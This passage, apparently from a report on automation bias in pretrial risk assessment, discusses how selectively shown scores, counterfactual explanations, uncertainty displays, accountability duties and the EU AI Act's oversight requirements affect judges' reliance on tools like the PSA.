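Compared with always showing scores, withholding them at random made people less accurate, and withholding them selectively made people more accurate. The last row is an upper limit because it required knowing the outcomes. It is higher than the average for the score alone, about 0.80, so people and scores together could in principle do better than either alone.

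The right-hand column shows that people gave a score far more weight when they saw it only some of the time, even when it appeared at random. They may have assumed that a score shown only sometimes must be worth following. A court that rarely showed scores could therefore make each one more influential, including the wrong ones.

Much of the program's success may also come from a tendency to reveal the score when it is lower than the person's own estimate. About two-thirds of these defendants neither missed court nor were arrested, so the lower of two estimates is usually closer to the outcome. A rule that always revealed the score in such cases, and only then, would be right about two-thirds of the time, not far short of the program's 74 percent. The errors fit this explanation, since the program had a lower false positive rate than always showing the score (23 versus 38 percent) but a higher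 false negative rate (51 versus 42 percent).

A court might welcome that trade-off, since fewer people would be wrongly marked as risky. But it is a choice about whom to release, and the judge might not realize that anyone had made it. Calculating a score and then hiding it from the judge would also be hard to defend in a hearing, because an attorney could reasonably ask to see it.

### Explanations

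An explanation could help a judge reject a wrong score by showing which facts the score depends on. For example, it might show that a defendant's recommendation would drop from electronic monitoring to a monthly phone call if he had missed one court date instead of two. The judge would then have good reason to ask what happened on the second date.

Statements like this are called counterfactual explanations. The usual method is to search for the smallest change in the recorded facts that would alter the program's output. This is easy with the PSA because a computer can check every combination of its nine facts.

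In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) had eight sitting judges think aloud while reading such explanations. The judges came from two states, had an average of 16 years on the bench, and already used the PSA. Over Zoom, each judge read a few invented defendants' files, made a decision with the PSA's recommendation, and then saw which single changes to the record would have made that recommendation milder or stricter.

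At first, the judges mistook the changes for new facts. One thought that a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Others were puzzled that the same man could have become both more and less risky. One asked which version of the defendant to decide about, and another said they were "at an impasse".

After the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges set them aside, saying their job was to decide about the actual defendant. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", a question that gave the paper its title. For the last four judges, the researchers added a live lesson on how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then describe an explanation correctly, but they still didn't use it.

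Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Lawyers learn to reason about hypotheticals concerning what the defendant did, such as whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had driven more carefully. The explanations were instead about how the PSA works, which is useful only to someone who is wondering whether to trust it.

One judge in eight did see a use for them. If a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would start to doubt the tool's arithmetic. The judge might also use the sensitive fact to prompt questions in a live hearing, such as whether someone with old missed court dates had since been through treatment. The designers had hoped for this kind of response.

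The study is too small to show how often judges would react in these ways. Explanations are meant to catch errors, but a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction in one for a real conviction could jail someone because of it.

Explanations can also make people trust a tool more whether or not it is right. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased trust in incorrect recommendations, and one in which the explanations did so without describing how the program actually worked. The list of facts in Green and Chen's experiment helped people tell good scores from bad ones when assessing loans but not when assessing defendants.

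A plain list of inputs is probably the most useful explanation for a court. Most of the eight judges said they paid more attention to the PSA's nine facts than to its scores. One accepted the recommendation when a score was at either end of the scale and went back to the individual facts when it was in the middle. This saves time, but if a clerk has attached another person's convictions to the file, the mistake can produce a very high score, and the judge would then accept the recommendation without rechecking the facts.

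### Showing uncertainty

A printout that showed how uncertain each score is could, in principle, lead the commissioner from the earlier example to rely less on weak scores and just as much on strong ones, which a general warning can't do. If the score's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points for one defendant and 30 for another, he should give the first score a weight of 0.8 and the second about 0.3.

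Individual scores are uncertain even when a tool performs well on average. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, the two models differed only in whether their training data covered one year of past applicants or two. Yet they placed the average applicant about one and a half bands apart on a ten-band scale, and their placements differed most for applicants in the middle, where the right decision is least obvious.

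The admissions officers saw one score and did not see that another model disagreed, so the experiment can't show what people do when they know a score is uncertain. It does show that professionals can be fairly insensitive to an arbitrary difference between scores even when no one has warned them. If the officers had been anchoring on the number, a bigger gap between the two scores should have produced a bigger difference in admissions. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern, and the few significant effects at particular gaps pointed in opposite directions.

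They offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used the scores but treated small differences as noise. Courts would want the second approach, because it reduces the influence of unreliable differences and keeps the benefit of the score.

The university presented its score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention. It attached no recommendation or cutoff, and officers also read essays and letters. A bail grid usually has both recommendations and cutoffs, so a one-point difference can move a defendant into a different box. Removing the boxes might reduce a score's influence more than printing a margin of error beside it, although Lee and colleagues tested neither change.

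### Having to justify the decision

People who expect to defend a decision have a reason to check the advice behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found in research on cockpit automation that social accountability reduced automation bias.

Accountability helps pilots tell wrong advice from right advice because they can check a doubtful warning against the other instruments. In court, it should likewise help judges and attorneys catch errors in the record, but not errors in the prediction itself.

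Accountability may instead increase reliance on the part that nobody can check, if judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, as Albright suggested for Kentucky. In the April 2025 version of her paper, she estimates the effect of lenient recommendations at 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, somewhat less than her earlier estimate. Green and Chen also warn that people who use automated systems may feel less responsible for their decisions, an effect that earlier researchers called a "moral buffer."

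The effect of a duty to give reasons depends on which decisions it covers. Many courts ask judges to explain only their overrides, which makes agreeing easier whether the score is right or wrong. If judges also had to name the facts that supported following a recommendation, they would have to look at the record in both cases. A commissioner about to order cash bail because of two missed court dates would at least have to find them there. A court that hears 40 defendants in an afternoon doesn't have time for this in every case, so it might ask for reasons only when someone is going to jail.

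Judges also answer to the people who run their courts. One of the eight judges in the study of explanations said trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations because the program was a kind of pilot and people wanted to assess how well it worked. The judge did so even when a condition seemed too demanding. Yacoby and colleagues note that this conflicts with statements by the PSA's developer and policymakers that judges are free to depart from the recommendations. A warning about automation bias would do little to change the decisions of a judge who is following an instruction.

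### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias as something that people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of.

Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, explains that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judicial authorities establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case. In her view, software that predicts outcomes for criminal courts clearly belongs in that category. The Act as adopted also required organizations that supply or use AI to ensure their staff understood its risks, and she counts over-reliance among the risks that courts should cover.

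Some risk scores might still escape these rules. Gültekin-Várkonyi points out that tools built on fixed rules may not meet the legal definition of AI, even though they can affect people just as much. A European court that adopted a simple points system like the PSA could argue that it wasn't using AI, although a judge would be no less likely to anchor on the result.

Awareness is also a modest thing to require, and the *Loomis* cautions, which aim at something similar, did not change people's decisions.

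Human oversight may even reduce accuracy. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) found that keeping a person in charge made people more willing to use automated recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. A court could meet an oversight requirement with such a monitor, and wrong scores would still pass through while outsiders gained confidence in the system.
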